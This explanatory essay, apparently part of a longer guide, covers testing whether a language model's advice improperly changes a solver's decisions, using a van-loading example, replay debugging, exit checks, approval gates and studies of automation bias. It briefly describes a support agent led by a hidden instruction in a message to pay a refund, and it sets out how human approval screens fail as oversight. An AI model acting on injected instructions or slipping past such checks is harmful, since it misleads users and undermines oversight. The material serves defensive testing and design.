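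Goguen and Meseguer also defined a conditional version, in which commands have no effect as long as a stated condition holds. A builder can declare exceptions in the same way, for example "hints do not change the load unless two loads tie". They objected to leaving a trusted component free to break the general policy and wanted precise rules for what each component may do, and an exception for hints should be just as precise.

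### Four kinds of advice for every case

The acceptance test runs each case with four kinds of advice.

| Advice | Example for van 7 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Gives the reference answer |
| Normal | Whatever the model suggests | Shows ordinary use |
| Irrelevant | Start from a load of van 8's pallets | Shows whether the harness discards hints that don't apply |
| Deliberately wrong | Start from A and D | Shows whether a bad hint changes the load |

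The tester deliberately writes wrong advice instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake. Every field that carries a hint needs its own wrong value, because one field may be safe when another is not. Some of the advice should also include a claim that doesn't belong in its field, as in "try A first, and the capacity is really 1,100 kg".

1. Fix the binding inputs, the solver's version and its settings, and write down which differences are acceptable.
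2. Run the case twice without advice, to see whether the solver varies on its own.
3. Run it with each of the other kinds of advice.
4. Compare the problems that the solver received, leaving out the fields declared as hints. They must match exactly.
5. Compare the solver's status and the accepted answer. For the van, take the answer from the loading sheet, since a fault in the report could change the load after the solver has finished.
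6. Compare the times, and check that bad advice does not push any run past the builder's limit.

### Which differences to accept

Some differences do no harm. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest choosing in advance the properties of a result that later steps rely on. If π(*y*) stands for those properties of result *y*, then two results *y* and *y*′ are equivalent when

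π(*y*) = π(*y*′).

For a change to a program, π might include the program's behavior in tests and any new dependencies, but not variable names. For the van, it might include whether the load fits, what the load is worth and the solver's status. Anyone who chooses π after seeing the results can dismiss almost any difference by leaving it out of π.

At 900 kg, pallets B and D are worth the same as pallets C and D. If the company doesn't care which pair travels, π includes only the worth, and either pair passes. If it has a tie-breaking rule, π must include the pallets, and a hint that switches the pair fails the test.

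**Numerical tolerance.** With a 10% tolerance, a hint can legitimately lead the solver to stop at pallets A and D, worth 45, as explained earlier. But a faulty harness that forces A into the load also produces 45. The builder should test first at zero tolerance, which rules out the legitimate explanation, and then at the working tolerance to see how far hints move the result. To allow for rounding, computed values can differ by, say, one part in a million, but the list of pallets must match exactly.

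A solver that uses several processors or stops at a time limit may return different loads for identical inputs. Running it on one processor and limiting search steps instead of time often removes this variation. If some remains, the tester has to compare how often the load changes without advice and with wrong advice. Suppose the load differs from the usual one in 2 of 100 runs without advice and in 15 of 100 with wrong advice. The 95% Wilson ranges for the true rates are about 0.6% to 7% and 9% to 23%. These ranges don't overlap, so the advice almost certainly has an effect.

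### The hint that gained authority

Suppose the test of van 7 at zero tolerance gives these results. In every run, the solver reports a gap of zero.

| Run | Advice | Problem the solver received | Load | Worth | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Original | B + C | 48 | 12 |
| 2 | None | Original | B + C | 48 | 13 |
| 3 | Normal: start from B and C | Original | B + C | 48 | 8 |
| 4 | Normal: try B first | Changed | B + C | 48 | 9 |
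| 5 | Irrelevant: start from van 8's load | Original | B + C | 48 | 12 |
| 6 | Irrelevant: try pallet K first | Original | B + C | 48 | 12 |
| 7 | Wrong: start from A and D | Original | B + C | 48 | 16 |
| 8 | Wrong: try A first | Changed | A + D | 45 | 9 |

The starting load passes the test, because bad advice in run 7 added 4 milliseconds and changed nothing else. "Try first" is no longer only advisory, because in run 8 it lowered the load's worth from 48 to 45. The harness had turned "try A first" into the constraint "A must travel", and the solver correctly proved that A and D were the best load for that narrower problem.

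Run 4 has the same fault. "Try B first" became "B must travel", but the best load contains B anyway, so the sheet looks right and only comparing the two problems reveals the error. A tester who used only good advice and checked only the loads would have passed this system.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that wrong advice changes the answer in a share *p* of all cases. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A builder who wants 95% confidence that *p* is below 1% needs enough cases for

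0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The test therefore needs 299 cases without a failure. The formula 3/*p* gives nearly the same number. Showing that *p* is below 5% takes 59 clean cases, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Twenty clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

A builder who accepts one failure needs 473 cases to show that *p* is below 1%. The builder has to set this limit before testing, because adding cases after a failure until the figures look good invalidates the confidence level.

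The cases must also be different problems, drawn from the work the system will do. If the solver is deterministic, repeating the van 7 case another 298 times adds no information. Each case takes five runs, two without advice and one of each of the other three kinds, so 299 cases take 1,495 runs. Those runs still count as 299 cases, because the five runs in each case share the same pallets.

A test case can reveal a fault only if obeying the advice would change the answer. Obeying "try B first" would not do so for van 7, so that case can't reveal one. The tester can check this by solving the case with the advice added as a constraint. If the best worth doesn't fall, the case needs worse advice. The test result holds only for wrong advice similar to the advice tested, and an attacker could look for worse advice.

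With one small van and four pallets, a tester can try every hint on its own in twenty runs, because there are sixteen possible starting loads and four choices of which pallet to try first. For the system as a whole, changing the code may help more than testing another thousand cases. If the function that reads hints can set only the search order and cannot add constraints, "try A first" cannot become "A must travel".

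### Finding where the advice got in

The failed comparison shows that a hint had influence. The logs show where it entered.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's advice | None | Try A first |
| Constraints from the harness | Weight at most 1,000 kg | Weight at most 1,000 kg; A must travel |
| Solver's result | B + C, best load | A + D, best load |
| Loading sheet | B + C | A + D |

After the advice itself, the constraints are the first thing to differ, so the fault is in the code that builds them. Someone who looked only at the last two rows might have blamed the solver.

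When the model makes several decisions in a run, reading the logs may not be enough to tell which one caused a bad outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction, decides to pay a refund and then pays it, where the payment only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's program has the model redo one step, continues the run from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so harmless early steps can appear to matter. The program therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step that, when redone, still clearly changes how often the outcome recurs. So far Shah has tested this only on artificial cases with a known cause.

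Replay can also test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a system that records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision. A developer can then take some steps from the recording and run the others live with new code. For run 8, the replay would supply the recorded advice, "try A first", and run the corrected harness and the solver live. If the sheet now lists B and C, the repair works for this case, and the recording becomes a permanent test that needs no model call. Taking every step from the recording would not test the repair, because the replay would return the old constraints whatever the new code did.

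Chawla and Koul tried this on six small incidents. In one, a trading tool treated an order for about $1,000 of stock as an order for 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, partial replay rejected the faulty code and accepted the repair, while full replay rejected both. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and partial replay caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them didn't change how the tools handled the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. A recording tests only one input, just as run 4 tests only one piece of advice. The models in these incidents were simulated, and the same people wrote the faults, the repairs and the tests, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would find.

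For a replay to be faithful, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires a fixed task, program and configuration, ordinary code that behaves deterministically, a record of every outside response that affects the run, and a check that each recorded response matches the request it is used to answer. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) handles that last check by storing each model response under a fingerprint of the complete request. If a repair makes the agent send a new request, the recording will contain no response to it, and *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) advises deciding beforehand how to handle this case. It also warns that setting a random seed does not guarantee that a model will repeat its output.

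### Where a result takes effect

Advice can vary freely until something acts on it. Mandl and colleagues call their design based on this point the deterministic envelope. Inside the envelope, a model may try different approaches, and everything it produces counts as a draft. A draft becomes official only if it passes an exit check, whose conditions are fixed in advance and can't be changed by the model. The check belongs just before a later step relies on the result, or before the result causes a change that is hard to undo. For the van, the check runs before the loading sheet prints.

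In their example, an agent adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment program. One version passes every condition. Another uses an unapproved software library, so the exit check rejects it. A third has different code but the same relevant properties as the accepted version, so it passes too. But if no condition mentions lowercase letters, one accepted version may allow them in account numbers and another may refuse them.

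An exit check therefore guarantees less than noninterference. It ensures that any accepted result meets the conditions, but several results may do so. If the only condition is that the load fits the van, A and D pass, as do B and C, and a hint can affect which is chosen. Requiring proof that no better load exists prevents this, except when loads tie for best.

The envelope is only a design, and Mandl and colleagues report no measurements of it. They do cite an experiment on related controls, in which fixing the order of steps, forcing the choice of tool and checking the output had mixed effects on repeatability. Adding a schema check of the agent's plan before any tool was called removed the remaining variation in most configurations.

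Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a way to judge advice for industrial plants. They judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. Code puts each proposal through five gates:

- The record is complete and valid.
- The evidence is current and supports the decision.
- The advice addresses the hazard.
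- The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for an unsafe action. Holding, verifying and passing the decision to a person can all be correct responses. The framework has three levels of authority: advising, proposing actions for approval, and acting within set limits. It can reduce a model's authority when the evidence gets worse, but does not increase it because of arguments in the model's output.

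A proposal to load A and B into van 7 would fail because of its consequences, however well the model explained it. A and D would pass, and only the ranking after the gates could favor B and C. ADMITBench provides a design and working code but no measurements of models. The same team wrote both of its plant profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and nobody has yet tested how operators respond to its verdicts.

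### When a person makes the decision

Many designs leave the final decision to a person. Researchers have tested this arrangement much as a builder would test a solver, by keeping the case fixed and changing the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% range 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of their recommendations contained errors, so the loss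 on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

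In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the model was wrong.

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the model's answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Deference was far higher when a citation appeared to support the answer, but the citation may not have caused all of the increase. Citations were not assigned at random, and a subtle question could make both the wrong answer and its source look convincing.

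These results also show that noninterference is the wrong goal for a person, because a physician who ignored all advice would have passed the test and kept the 110 errors. People need to accept good advice and resist bad advice, so a test has to measure both. The physicians in this study did each about 64% of the time.

Helping people judge the advice reduces the problem. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians reviewed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is also advice from models, so it could be green on a mistake that all of them share.

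Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Asking for the person's answer first takes little effort, but the physicians in Chanda's study answered first and still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

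Approval screens usually do the reverse, showing the proposed action and asking for a yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. A test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify fewer prompts, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

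Other evidence also suggests that user review is an unreliable safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A more informative review screen may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

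A company therefore can't rely on an approval screen to keep the model advisory. The screen works best for rare decisions that depend on something only the person knows, such as which of two tied loads a customer needs today. Code should check everything else before the screen appears. To measure how often dispatchers still approve bad loads, a company can plant some among the real ones and intercept any approved ones before the crew sees them. If a dispatcher approves 3 of 20, the true rate could be from about 5% to 36%, so the test needs more cases than most companies would think to run.
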